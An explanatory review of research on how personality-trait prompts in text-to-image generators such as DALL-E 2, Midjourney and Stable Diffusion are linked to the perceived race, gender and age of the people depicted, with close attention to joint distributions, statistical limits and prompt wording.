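# Measuring how personality-trait prompts are linked to race, gender and age in image generators

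## What the test asks and the terms it uses

Text-to-image generators, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Midjourney, turn a written description into a picture. A user who types "a portrait of a reliable person" gets a face that viewers will perceive as having a particular gender, race and age, though the request specified none of these. Since about 2022, researchers have repeatedly sent such requests to generators and counted the people in the pictures. They want to know whether personality words produce some kinds of people more often than others, and in particular certain combinations of race, gender and age, such as older white men.

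A trait prompt asks for a picture of a person described only by a personality adjective. The neutral prompt, "a portrait of a person", is the same request without the adjective.

### How a generator fills in what the prompt leaves open

Adjectives such as "sincere" or "powerful" carry almost no information about looks. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023), in *A Friendly Face*, write that a model must therefore "fill in the blanks" with cultural knowledge learned from its training data. Developers collect these data from the web, as millions or billions of captioned pictures. Typically, a text encoder converts the prompt into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. A second network then starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the embedding, until a picture remains. Training fits this network to the distribution of its example pictures,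 so if most web portraits with "reliable" in the caption show men, male faces become the likelier result for that word.

In *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey of the field, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) describe a sharpening effect, in which the most common kind of person in the training data tends to become even more common in the output. They cite an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues in which about 10% of the people generated for the prompt "engineer" were women, compared with 25% in the training images.

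Many newer generators add a language model, which interprets and expands the prompt under standing instructions from the developer. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in two steps, e = f(u; s) and x = g(e, ε). The language model f turns the user's prompt u and the standing instructions s into an embedding e, and the image network g turns e and random noise ε into a picture x. On 1,024 prompts about occupations, four generators with a language model showed more demographic skew than four with a plain text encoder. This comparison is weak evidence by itself because the two sets of generators differ in many other ways. The researchers found stronger evidence when they deleted s. The embeddings of neutral occupation prompts, which are computed before the image network runs, lost some of their association with gender.

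Each run starts from fresh noise ε, so the same prompt produces a different picture each time. If one picture of a reliable person shows a white man of sixty, that is weak evidence of what the model usually draws. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "semantic defaults" for a model's distribution over whatever a prompt leaves unstated. In its example, a slow generator and its faster replacement both draw plausible cars, and only repeated runs reveal that they favour different colours. When the prompt named the colour, the gap between the slow and fast versions shrank by 74% to 90%, which is good evidence that the gap came from what the prompt had left unstated.

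A generator can also leave out details that the prompt doesn't specify. Fraser and colleagues distinguish between responding to a vague prompt with an ambiguous picture, such as one of someone facing away from the camera, and responding with a varied set of pictures that covers the possibilities. They take this distinction from earlier work by Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran. The word "portrait" makes a generator more likely to show a face, and so to produce a picture that researchers can count.

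### The neutral prompt and the perceived person

Image generators favor some demographic groups even when the prompt names no personality trait. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, sent four plain requests to two commercial generators, 400 times each. For "a person, photorealistic", OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced 64% men, with a mean apparent age of 31. Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced 99% women, with a mean apparent age of 28. Across all four wordings, software classified about 97% of the people in OpenAI's images and 96% of those in Google's as white.

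Suppose that "a reliable person" yields 64% men in both the OpenAI and Google generators. That matches the OpenAI generator's result for the neutral prompt, so the adjective has had no effect there, but it is far from the Google generator's neutral result. Without the neutral prompt, we couldn't see this difference. The rest of the wording also has to stay fixed, since GPT Image 1.5 produced 99% men for "a human being" and 27.5% for "someone".

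"Men" and "white" here describe how a generated face is perceived, because the face belongs to nobody and has no true race, gender or age. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, therefore label perceived attributes, meaning the race, gender or age that a viewer or a classifier assigns to the image. Balestri's 64% is the share of faces that software classified as male.

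### Traits in, people out

Psychologists have mostly studied stereotypes by naming a group and asking which traits people associate with it. *Competent Men and Warm Women* (Otterbacher, Bates and Clough, 2017) describes the classic instrument, a trait checklist that Katz and Braly used at Princeton in the 1930s. Students received a list of character traits and marked the ones that best described various ethnic and racial groups. Fraser and colleagues point out that a trait prompt reverses this procedure, since the researcher supplies the trait and observes which people the generator depicts.

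Results from the two directions need not agree. A checklist gets at something like the probability of a trait given a group, while a trait prompt gives the probability of a group given a trait. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(group | trait) = P(trait | group) × P(group) / P(trait)

The term P(group) complicates the measurement because a group that seldom appears in a generator's pictures can stay rare under every adjective, even if the training captions strongly tie an adjective to it. For example, if older Black women made up 1% of the neutral images and 4% of the images for "a wise person", the adjective would have quadrupled their share, but 96% of the images for that prompt would still show other people.

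Before image generators were in wide use, Otterbacher and colleagues reversed the checklist with a search engine. In the British, American, Indian and South African versions of Microsoft's Bing, they searched for "person" and then for "X person", with each of 68 traits in place of X, requesting up to 1,000 images per search. Image-recognition software tagged every result. The researchers kept only the photographs, roughly 300 per trait, and used gendered words in the tags to sort them into women, men and other (mostly mixed groups and unclear cases).

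The results for plain "person" showed more than twice as many men as women, and the gap was widest among the top results. At its narrowest, the split was 42% men and 18% women. The automatic labels missed slightly more photographs of women than of men, but this hardly affects the finding, because human annotators who checked 1,000 British results found 55% men and 27% women among the photographs.

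The four markets agreed on 41 of the 68 traits, and a cluster analysis split those 41 into three groups. Words such as "ambitious", "intelligent" and "rational" brought up 38% men and 19% women on average, while words such as "emotional", "sensitive" and "warm" brought up 23% men and 37% women. The third group, which was gender-neutral, leaned slightly towards men. Otterbacher and colleagues interpret this as the familiar stereotype of competent men and warm women, but some traits don't fit it. "Lazy" and "gullible" were in the group with more men, "self-confident" was in the group with more women, and "caring" was in the neutral group.

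They also looked at how the photographs portrayed people. In the "person" photographs, the software attached power-related tags to 64% of the men and 35% of the women. For "ambitious person", the share rose to 68% for men and fell to 28% for women. This penalty for women was statistically significant across the competence traits as a whole, and showing equal numbers of men and women would not have removed it.

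The study recorded only gender, in two categories, so its data cannot show whether the men Bing generated for "ambitious" were mostly white or mostly over fifty.

### Separate and joint distributions

Counting race and age as well would help less than one might expect, because separate distributions, such as the shares by gender and the shares by age, don't show how these attributes combine. Suppose a trait prompt yields 100 images, of which 50 show women and 50 show people under 40. The shares would be the same whether all of the women were under 40 or none were.

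| | Even spread: women | Even spread: men | Two types only: women | Two types only: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| 40 and over | 25 | 25 | 0 | 50 |

Each combination of attributes, such as "woman under 40", is a cell, and the shares of images in all the cells make up the joint distribution. The separate distributions of gender and age don't determine the joint distribution. If 100 images are split evenly between women and men, and evenly between younger and older people, the number of younger women, x, can be anything from 0 to 50. There are then 50 − x younger men, 50 − x older women and x older men. With more attributes, the separate distributions leave more of the joint distribution undetermined. Naik and Nushi used two genders, seven races and four age bands, which makes 56 cells. The three separate distributions contain ten independent numbers, while the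 joint distribution contains 55.

Online images show an imbalance like the one in the lopsided half of the table. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites including Google, Wikipedia and IMDb and found women represented as younger than men across occupations and social roles. The US census shows no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. A generator trained on such images could easily pair youth with women and age with men even if the separate counts for gender and age looked balanced.

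The argument for looking at combinations comes from law. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, criticised American courts for treating discrimination along a single axis, race or sex, and called the missing dimension intersectionality. In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, five Black women challenged a seniority system. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman hired after 1970 lost her job in a later round of layoffs by seniority. The court would not let the plaintiffs combine sex and race in one claim. It found no sex discrimination for the seniority system to perpetuate, because General Motors had hired women before 1964. Those women were white, so counting women as a single group hid the absence of Black women.

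Another of Crenshaw's cases shows how dividing data into cells can leave too few examples in each. In *Moore v Hughes Helicopter*, the court confined the plaintiff to statistics on Black women alone, which left a sample too small to prove anything. Image studies have the same problem, since 100 images spread over 56 cells average fewer than two per cell.

Crenshaw wrote that the intersectional experience "is greater than the sum of racism and sexism", and psychologists have found something similar in stereotypes. Ghavami and Peplau (2013) had students list attributes for groups defined by race, by gender or by both. According to *Sexism and Stereotypes*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, the students described Middle Eastern women as quiet, family oriented and housewives, but did not describe Middle Eastern people in general or Middle Eastern men in these ways. Twelve of the 15 most common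 stereotypes about Black men were also among the most common about Black people, compared with five for Black women. If image generators learn such stereotypes from captions, they could link a trait to a combination of race and gender without linking it to either one alone. This is a reason to examine each combination separately, but these findings don't show what generators produce.

Park and colleagues saw attributes change together in generated images. The prompt "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair, though it mentioned neither race nor hair. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) counted faces by combination of attributes, using 1,000 faces generated with a neutral prompt from each of eight models. They single out young Black women, defining "young" as under 40, and use the generator FLUX as an example. Its faces were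 36% female and 8.8% Black, but only 1.9% were young Black women.

That example is much less surprising given FLUX's separate rates for young, female and Black faces. If age, gender and race varied independently, those rates would give 0.785 × 0.36 × 0.088, or about 25 young Black women per 1,000 faces. FLUX produced 19, and a count of that size typically varies by about five through chance alone. Other generators provide stronger examples.

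| Generator | Young | Female | Black | Young Black women expected per 1,000 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 78.5% | 36.0% | 8.8% | 25 | 19 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 97.4% | 17.2% | 13.9% | 23 | 6 |
| Qwen-Image | 82.1% | 12.7% | 20.1% | 21 | 17 |
| Wan2.1 | 98.1% | 47.2% | 20.0% | 93 | 64 |

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Wan2.1 produced far fewer young Black women than their separate distributions of race, gender and age imply, a shortfall that only a joint count of the three could have revealed. The other four generators produced no young Black women, but they also produced almost no Black people, which a count by race alone would have revealed.

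Wan2.1 also shows how much a result depends on the reference distribution, which is the distribution researchers compare a prompt's images against. Wei and colleagues use world population shares, which imply 5.3% young Black women. Wan2.1 produces 6.4% and is the only one of the eight models above 5.3%. But its 6.4% is about a third lower than the figure implied by its own shares of young, female and Black faces.

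Naik and Nushi claim that personality traits are linked to a limited set of combinations of race, gender and age. Testing this requires a measure of concentration, the degree to which a prompt's images fall into few of these combinations, or cells. A fair test also has to account for how concentrated the images already are when the prompt has no trait adjective. Wei and colleagues divided their neutral faces into 24 cells, using two genders, four racial groups and three age bands. On average, 16.5 of the 24 cells each held less than 1% of the faces. A trait prompt whose images fall mostly into seven or eight cells may therefore be no more concentrated than the neutral prompt.

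## Two 2023 studies of trait prompts and what they found

In 2023, Naik and Nushi, both at Microsoft, published their claim about limited combinations of race, gender and age. The same year, Fraser and colleagues presented a smaller study that used adjectives from a psychological theory of stereotypes at a workshop on creative AI. Few others had tried trait prompts by then. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) lists both papers among a handful on personal characteristics and interests, while much more work dealt with gender and occupations.

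The results are now historical, because newer generators have replaced the ones in both studies. Both teams tested OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which was due to shut down on 12 May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder*. OpenAI recommended GPT Image 1.5, the model in Balestri's study, as one of the replacements, but has since scheduled that model to shut down on 1 December 2026.

### How the two teams made and labelled their images

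Naik and Nushi took 63 adjectives from earlier psychological research and asked DALL-E 2 for portraits of a person described by each one. For each adjective, they kept the first 50 images in which software detected a person, 3,150 in total. They had planned to include Stable Diffusion, but for some adjectives more than half of its images showed no people, so their trait results come from DALL-E 2 alone.

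Three crowd workers labelled each image for gender (male or female), race (the seven FairFace categories) and age (child, 18–40, 40–60 or over 60). The researchers used the answer that at least two workers gave, and recorded "unclear" if all three disagreed.

Fraser and colleagues examined whether generators reproduce stereotypes that psychologists had already documented. They used the ABC model, in which Koch and colleagues describe stereotypes of social groups along three dimensions: agency (power and status), beliefs (from conservative to progressive) and communion (warmth and honesty). Each dimension consists of pairs of opposite traits, with six pairs for agency (such as powerless–powerful and poor–wealthy), four for beliefs (such as traditional–modern) and six for communion (such as dishonest–sincere).

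In October 2022 the three researchers used DALL-E 2, Midjourney v3 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate 12 images for each of the 32 adjectives and 24 for the neutral prompt, or 408 images per generator. They labelled the images themselves, recording skin colour instead of race, and averaged their labels as numbers. For example, if two of them marked a person's skin as darker (+1) and one as in between (0), the image's skin-colour score was 0.67. They scored gender and age the same way. They left out images that gave no visual cue to the attribute.

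The researchers used surveys of North American stereotypes to predict which people would appear in images generated from words at each end of a trait dimension, such as agency. To test a prediction about agency, they used a Mann–Whitney U test to compare up to 72 images for high-agency words with up to 72 for low-agency words. The test pairs every high-agency image with every low-agency image and counts how often the high-agency image scores higher, with ties counting as half. If the adjectives made no difference, the count would be about half the number of pairs. The researchers called a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

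| Prediction | Midjourney | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agency: more men | Held | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| High agency: lighter skin | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| High agency: older | Held | Reversed | No clear difference |
| Progressive beliefs: lighter skin | Held | No clear difference | Held |
| Progressive beliefs: younger | No clear difference | Held | Held |
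| High communion: more women | Held | No clear difference | Held |
| High communion: lighter skin | No clear difference | Reversed | Reversed |
| High communion: older | Reversed | Reversed | No clear difference |

Of the 24 predictions, eight held and five were significantly reversed. Chance alone would make only one or two of 24 tests significant, so most of the 13 differences are probably real for the adjectives tested. They may not extend to other words for the same dimension, because the images at each end come from only four to six adjectives, and one or two unusual words can produce a significant result for the whole group.

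The tests also compare opposite adjectives only with each other, not with the neutral prompt, so they cannot detect a shift that both ends of a dimension share. Stable Diffusion may have had such a shift, because its neutral images leaned towards women while its trait images leaned towards men overall.

### Gender

Fourteen of Naik and Nushi's 63 adjectives produced only men, and five produced at least as many women as men.

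| Only men | At least as many women as men |
|---|---|
| boastful, decisive, dogmatic, egoistic, energetic, gullible, industrious, intelligent, moral, rational, reliable, self-critical, striving, strong-minded | affectionate, harmonious, sensitive, supportive, warm |

For the other 44 adjectives, the images showed more men than women, but not only men. That by itself is weak evidence that the adjectives had an effect, since DALL-E 2 also produced 70% men for the plain prompt "person". The 14 all-male results are much stronger evidence, because if each image had a 70% chance of showing a man, the probability of 50 men in a row would be about two in 100 million.

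The evidence for the five adjectives in the right-hand column is weaker. If 30% of DALL-E 2's people were women, an adjective with no effect would produce at least 25 women in 50 images only about once in 400 tries. But the neutral figure also comes from just 50 images, according to the paper. (Microsoft's summary of the study, *Understanding social biases through the text-to-image generation lens*, mentions 500.) If the true share of women were 40%, which a sample of 50 cannot rule out, about six of the 63 adjectives would reach that level by chance. However, adjectives that did so by chance would be unlikely to have such similar meanings.

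Naik and Nushi conclude that DALL-E 2 links competence with men and warmth with women, as Bing's image search did in the study by Otterbacher and colleagues. That stereotype explains why "intelligent", "rational" and "strong-minded" are on the all-male list, but not why "gullible", "boastful" and "moral" are, since none of these describes competence.

Fraser and colleagues found a similar contrast in Midjourney, which generated more men for words such as "high-status", "dominating", "dishonest" and "unpleasant", and more women for "powerless", "friendly" and "likable". They found no significant gender difference on any of the three dimensions in DALL-E 2, because men were the majority at both ends of each.

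The two teams mostly used different words, which could explain why their results for the same generator appear to disagree. Only five adjectives appear on both lists ("altruistic", "competitive", "egoistic", "friendly" and "trustworthy"), and none of them is among the five that gave Naik and Nushi as many women as men. Fraser and colleagues had replaced "warm" with "friendly" because generators could interpret "warm" as a temperature. They also pooled several adjectives at each end of a dimension, which can hide a strong effect of one word.

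### Race and skin colour

In Naik and Nushi's images, "ambitious" and "determined" were most strongly associated with Black people, and "vigorous" and "detached" with East Asian people. White people appeared especially often in images for "competent", "active", "rational" and "sympathetic", and also for "dominant" and "egoistic".

These findings compare adjectives with one another, so the result for "ambitious" doesn't mean that most people in the "ambitious" images were Black. The researchers show the shares only in charts, not as numbers. For most adjectives, the charts divide the images only into white, other and unclear. They show all seven racial categories for just the 12 adjectives with the most even mix. Those 12 include the four linked with Black and East Asian people, but not "rational" or "egoistic", so the charts don't show the race of the few non-white people in the images for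 those two.

At least 70% of DALL-E 2's images for the neutral prompt "person" showed white people, so a white majority under "competent" could partly be the generator's usual output. None of the 50 images for "person" showed an East Asian person. A group that makes up as much as about 6% of the generator's output for a prompt could be missing from 50 images by chance, but if East Asian people made up well over 6% of the images for "vigorous" or "detached", that would be hard to explain unless the adjective had an effect.

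Microsoft describes non-white people as linked with both positive traits (vigour, ambition, striving and independence) and negative ones (detachment, hardheartedness and conceit). Comparisons between positive and negative traits are unreliable here, because Naik and Nushi's chart of positive traits includes "lazy" and "dogmatic".

Fraser and colleagues predicted that agency would affect skin colour, with powerful and high-status people having lighter skin than powerless and low-status ones. They found no significant support for this in any generator. As they also predicted, progressive words produced lighter-skinned people in Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. In Midjourney, this came mainly from "modern" and "science-oriented", compared with "traditional" and "religious".

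The prediction failed outright for communion. Survey respondents rate white people as warmer and more trustworthy than Black people, but DALL-E 2 generated lighter-skinned people for "untrustworthy", "threatening" and "unpleasant", and Stable Diffusion did so for "dishonest" and "threatening".

In 2022, OpenAI modified DALL-E 2 to show a wider range of people when a prompt didn't specify their appearance. That can't fully explain the reversal, because Stable Diffusion showed it too, and its developers had rejected filtering of prompts and images.

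Fraser and colleagues suggest another possible cause, which they did not test: a generator might fail to learn some common stereotypes because few captions spell them out. People who write captions often leave out whatever they regard as normal. In one dataset of captioned photographs, annotators typically mentioned a baby's race only if the baby was Black or Asian.

### Age

In Naik and Nushi's images, people generated from the prompts "caring" and "altruistic" looked over 60 more often than people generated from other trait prompts. "Rational" and "tolerant" were most associated with people between 40 and 60, and "lazy", "ambitious" and "perfectionist" with people between 18 and 40.

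The last of these associations may have little to do with the adjectives, since 76% of the people in DALL-E 2's neutral images were between 18 and 40. The older faces for "caring" and "rational" are more informative because they differ from the generator's usual output, but it is hard to tell how much they differ without the percentages for each adjective.

The finding for "caring" and "altruistic" agrees with Fraser and colleagues' prediction that words for warmth and honesty would produce older people. In their own data, however, high-communion words produced significantly younger people in both DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. Generators can give very different ages for words with similar meanings, such as "kind" and "likable". All three generators strongly associated "likable" with youth and tended to make unpleasant people older.

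High agency was linked to older people in Midjourney, as predicted, but to younger people in DALL-E 2. All three generators, however, mostly drew young people for the neutral prompt. Fraser and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the developers aimed to produce attractive art, and Western art has traditionally favoured youth and beauty. They note that Midjourney and Stable Diffusion in particular were marketed as tools for making art.

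### The missing cross-tabulation

The claim about combinations appears only in the abstract of Naik and Nushi's paper. To support it directly, they would need a cross-tabulation, a table that counts the images for each combination. Neither the preprint nor the conference version contains one. Both report the trait results separately for gender, race and age, and Microsoft's summary discusses the traits only by race.

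Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* that most studies had examined a single attribute, such as gender, and that the field lacked systematic ways to measure combinations of attributes.

The separate results do settle part of the question for the 14 all-male adjectives. If every person is a man, half of the 56 cells are empty, and the racial shares of the images are also the racial shares of the men. The same is true of age. Only the relationship between race and age remains open, and even there the separate shares set limits. If a share w of the images show white people and a share m show people between 40 and 60, the share showing both must satisfy

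max(0, w + m − 1) ≤ share showing both ≤ min(w, m)

"Rational" is the adjective most likely to have concentrated its images in one combination of race, gender and age. It produced only men, was among the adjectives with the most white people, and was most associated with ages 40 to 60. The paper doesn't state the actual shares. But if, for example, 90% of the images showed white people and 60% showed people aged 40 to 60, we could conclude without a cross-tabulation that between 50% and 60% showed white men in that age range.

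The separate results for "ambitious" are much less informative. Its images had a relatively high share of Black people, were associated with ages 18 to 40, and showed more men than women. These three findings are compatible with the Black people being mostly young men, but also with their including many women and older people.

The results also don't show that trait prompts produce a narrower range of people than the neutral prompt. DALL-E 2's neutral images contained no East Asian, Southeast Asian or Middle Eastern people, which left at least 24 of the 56 cells empty. The samples are also small. Even a generator that sampled evenly from all 56 cells would leave about 23 of them empty in 50 images, so some cells will be empty with or without an adjective. The claim is well supported for gender with 14 adjectives and plausible for a full combination with "rational", but it is untested as a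 general statement about personality traits.

DALL-E 2 has been shut down, so a count of the combinations would have to come from the original images or labels. The labels might not be enough for images of more than one person, because workers had to tick every gender, age group and race present in an image on the questionnaire. For a picture of a young white woman beside an older Black man, they would tick two genders, two age groups and two races, with no record of which belonged together.

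### Combinations read from averages

Fraser and colleagues came closer to measuring combinations. They plotted each adjective by its average scores for skin colour and gender, and made similar plots for age and skin colour and for age and gender.

"Poor" stood out in all three generators for producing images of darker-skinned men. In DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, it also had the oldest and darkest-skinned people in the plot of age against skin colour. "Traditional" leaned towards darker-skinned women in all three, though only slightly in Midjourney, where the images often showed women in traditional dress from various cultures. "Competitive" leaned slightly towards darker-skinned men in Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and Midjourney typically showed athletes. In Stable Diffusion, "likable" and "powerful" were among the words linked to lighter-skinned women, and the result for "powerful"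 runs against the stereotype of powerful men.

Like separate distributions, the averages behind such a point leave the joint distribution open. Here are two possible sets of 12 images for the same adjective:

| People shown | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned men | 8 | 4 |
| Darker-skinned women | 0 | 4 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0 | 4 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 4 | 0 |

Both sets contain eight men and eight people with darker skin. If men and darker skin count as +1 and women and lighter skin as −1, the gender and skin-tone averages are both 0.33 in each set. The two sets would therefore appear as the same point, in the part of the plot for darker-skinned men. Yet set A has twice as many darker-skinned men as set B and no darker-skinned women.

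Averages are more informative near the corners of the plot. If g is the average gender score and s the average skin-colour score, the share of images that lean both male and darker-skinned is at least g + s − 1. If both averages are 0.8, at least 60% of the images show this combination. If both are 0.5, it's possible that none do, since half of the images could show men with medium skin and the other half gender-neutral people with darker skin. Fraser and colleagues describe the tendency for "poor" as strong, so many of its images probably did show darker-skinned men, but the plot doesn't show how many.

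The plot of age against gender for Midjourney should be read with the same care. Its points lie close to a straight line, from adjectives that produced images of older men to adjectives that produced images of younger women. No adjective produced mainly older women, and only "competitive" produced mainly younger men. This resembles the pairing of women with youth that Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan found in online images.

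But the line shows only that adjectives that produced more women also produced more young people. The women under any one adjective could still have been as old as the men. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is called the ecological fallacy. Older women could also have appeared under many adjectives without being the majority under any of them.

Fraser and colleagues call their results preliminary because they had few images and little variety in prompt wording. With 12 images per adjective, striking results can easily arise by chance. If a quarter of a generator's people were darker-skinned men and the adjectives had no effect, about one adjective in 18 would still show six or more of these men in 12 images. Among 32 adjectives, that would be one or two. The same word is much less likely to stand out by chance in three generators, so the result for "poor" is the most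 credible of the combined findings.

However, the two clearest combinations in the study involve words that most people would not call personality traits. "Poor" describes a person's economic position, and "traditional" describes their beliefs or, as Midjourney's images suggest, clothing. For ordinary personality traits such as "sincere" or "friendly", the study found differences in average gender, age or skin colour, but no combination that recurred across all three generators.

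## Choosing trait words, writing prompts and deciding which images count

Words such as "poor" and "traditional" ended up in an image test because researchers borrow their adjectives from psychology lists made for other purposes.

### Where the adjectives come from

Naik and Nushi took their adjectives from Abele and colleagues, who study agency ("decisive", "industrious") and communion ("supportive", "affectionate"). Naik and Nushi describe the words as uniform in valence (how favourable a word sounds) and in frequency across languages.

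How flattering a trait word is and how common it is both matter for an image test. If the agency words were mostly flattering and the communion words mostly unflattering, a difference between the two sets of images could come from the flattery rather than from agency or communion. Rare words are a problem because few training captions contain them, so a generator may have learned little about them.

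The list includes favourable words such as "reliable" and unfavourable ones such as "gullible" and "egoistic", so it isn't uniform in favourability. Naik and Nushi sorted it into positive and negative traits, but anyone who uses it to compare agency with communion still has to balance favourable and unfavourable words within each.

Koch's ABC model describes stereotypes of social groups, so it includes words such as "poor" and "religious" as well as personality traits. Fraser and colleagues give the example that North Americans may see tech entrepreneurs as wealthy, science-oriented and greedy. Only "greedy" is a personality trait, but all three are part of the stereotype.

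Fraser's team replaced five of Koch's words. "Warm" became "friendly", "cold", which could produce a person who was physically freezing, became "unfriendly", and the ambiguous "repellent" became "unpleasant". The team also replaced "unconfident" and "unassertive", which occur less than once per million words in a collection of American subtitles, with "meek" and "passive".

Naik and Nushi kept "warm", one of five adjectives in their study whose images showed at least as many women as men. Some of the images for "warm" may show people dressed for winter rather than kind people. The other four adjectives, such as "affectionate" and "supportive", have no obvious second meaning like this, so the overall pattern doesn't depend on "warm". Replacing "warm" with "friendly" can also cause a problem, because "friendly" is likely to produce smiling faces, and a smile can change how viewers label a face.

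The Big Five is a model of personality itself, with five dimensions that describe lasting dispositions: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. That makes it a better basis than the ABC model for a test of personality words, but the names of the dimensions are technical terms. Photo captions rarely use phrases like "a person high in conscientiousness", so a researcher would need to translate the dimensions into everyday adjectives, such as "organised" or "careless".

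### Personality and other descriptions of people

Many audits of image generators count almost any description of a person as a trait. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) lists "illegal person" and "poor person" as negative traits. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) covers attributes, actions, roles, family descriptions, emotions and ideologies. It classes "terrorist" as an ideology, along with "democratic", "communist" and "religious".

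These words can change who appears in a picture for quite different reasons.

| Kind of word | Examples | Why the people may differ from those for the neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | reliable, caring | The meaning favours no race, gender or age, so a difference suggests a learned association |
| Status | poor, wealthy | Wealth differs between groups in reality, and photographers may exaggerate the difference |
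| Looks | beautiful, grotesque | The word describes the face or body directly |
| Crime | thug, terrorist | News coverage and captions may use the word mostly for certain groups |
| Role | parent, grandparent | The meaning itself implies an age range |

If "a parent" produces fewer children and teenagers than "a person", the difference follows from the meaning of "parent", but the same change for "a reliable person" would be a stereotype.

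Averaging results across negative words can hide differences between words about looks and words about character. *Draw an Ugly Person* (2025) used 13 adjectives, some describing looks ("asymmetrical", "grotesque") and some describing character ("cruel", "selfish"). Men were the largest group for every adjective except "decaying" and "grotesque", which both describe looks. The adjectives whose images showed only white people, "cruel", "intolerant" and "selfish", all describe character.

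Some words are hard to classify. "Successful" could describe a person's wealth or temperament, and "competitive" made Midjourney draw athletes. Publishing the result for each word lets readers who disagree with the classification regroup the words.

### What the template does to the picture

The adjective goes into a template, such as "a portrait of a ___ person", and the template's wording also influences the picture. Naik and Nushi tried "a picture of", "a portrait of", "a photo of" and no opening at all. They wanted pictures with a prominent, actual human face, not one that was covered, blurred or far away. "Portrait" worked better in DALL-E 2 and "photo" in Stable Diffusion 1, so they used a different wording for each generator.

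Using "portrait" in one generator's prompts and "photo" in the other's is not a problem when researchers compare a trait prompt with a neutral prompt in the same generator, but it makes comparisons between generators less reliable. The neutral prompt produced 70% men in DALL-E 2 and 28% in Stable Diffusion, and some of that gap could come from the difference in wording.

"Portrait" also covers paintings and drawings. When Fraser and colleagues used "portrait of a ___ person", DALL-E 2 produced realistic colour photographs almost every time, but Midjourney tended to produce artistic interpretations and Stable Diffusion painterly, abstract images. Midjourney's "--testp" setting produced realistic but mostly black-and-white pictures. Adding "color photograph" made the colours so stylised that they obscured the subjects' skin. Adding "Kodak Portra 400", the name of a colour film, finally worked,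 and the researchers used it for Stable Diffusion as well.

Film names presumably work because photographers put them in their captions. If those photographers mostly take pictures of young, light-skinned people, the keyword could make such people more common in the output. Fraser and colleagues did not test this. Running the neutral prompt with and without the film name would measure the effect. Including the name in both the trait prompt and the neutral prompt keeps the comparison fair.

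*Demographic Stereotypes* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes using a more direct template, "a photo of the face of" followed by a description, to generate 100 images with Stable Diffusion. Asking for the face should reduce the number of people shown from behind, and it leaves less room for clothing and scenery that might influence the labels.

The noun also matters. With OpenAI's generator, Balestri found that switching between "someone" and "a human being" changed the share of men more than most adjectives probably would.

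### Whether the adjective changes the picture at all

A trait word may also have little visible effect. In *Trait Collapse in Text-to-Image Generation*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven generators could express a character's personality in story illustrations. They used 213 scenes from a collection of 80 stories and scored each main character from 1 to 7 on each Big Five dimension.

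They wrote up to four versions of the prompt for each scene. In one scene, Alice wishes she could shrink to fit through a small door. The versions were:

- the scene and Alice's appearance, with no trait labels
- the same text plus labels such as "High Openness, Low Conscientiousness"
- the same text and labels plus an emotion, "feeling Disappointment"
- the scene and her appearance plus visible cues, such as "forward-leaning curious posture", but no labels

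The language model GPT-4o then looked at each picture and estimated the character's five scores. To compare the estimate v̂ with the intended profile v, the researchers subtracted the midpoint, 4, from every score and calculated the cosine similarity:

alignment = (v̂ − 4) · (v − 4) / (‖v̂ − 4‖ × ‖v − 4‖)

An alignment of 1 means the two profiles point in the same direction, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that they are opposite. Alice's intended scores are 7 for openness, 3 for conscientiousness, 5 for extraversion, 4 for agreeableness and 3 for neuroticism. If GPT-4o scored a picture of a generically cheerful girl 5, 5, 6, 6 and 3 on the same traits, the alignment would be about 0.44. The actual average alignments without labels were not much higher.

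| Generator | No labels | Trait labels | Labels and emotion | Visible cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.446 | 0.392 | 0.408 | 0.467 |
| StoryDiffusion | 0.480 | 0.462 | 0.471 | 0.502 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.464 | 0.483 | 0.484 | 0.522 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.466 | 0.452 | 0.460 | 0.472 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 0.518 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.633 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.538 | not tested | not tested | 0.648 |
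| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 0.542 | not tested | not tested | 0.638 |

Trait labels, with or without an emotion, did not consistently improve results. Only one of ten comparisons with the unlabelled prompt showed a significant improvement, for Qwen-Image with trait labels alone. Ten independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 40% of the time. Visible cues raised the average in all seven generators, significantly in four. The researchers call the underlying problem "trait collapse", in which a character keeps the same face from scene to scene but not a recognisable personality.

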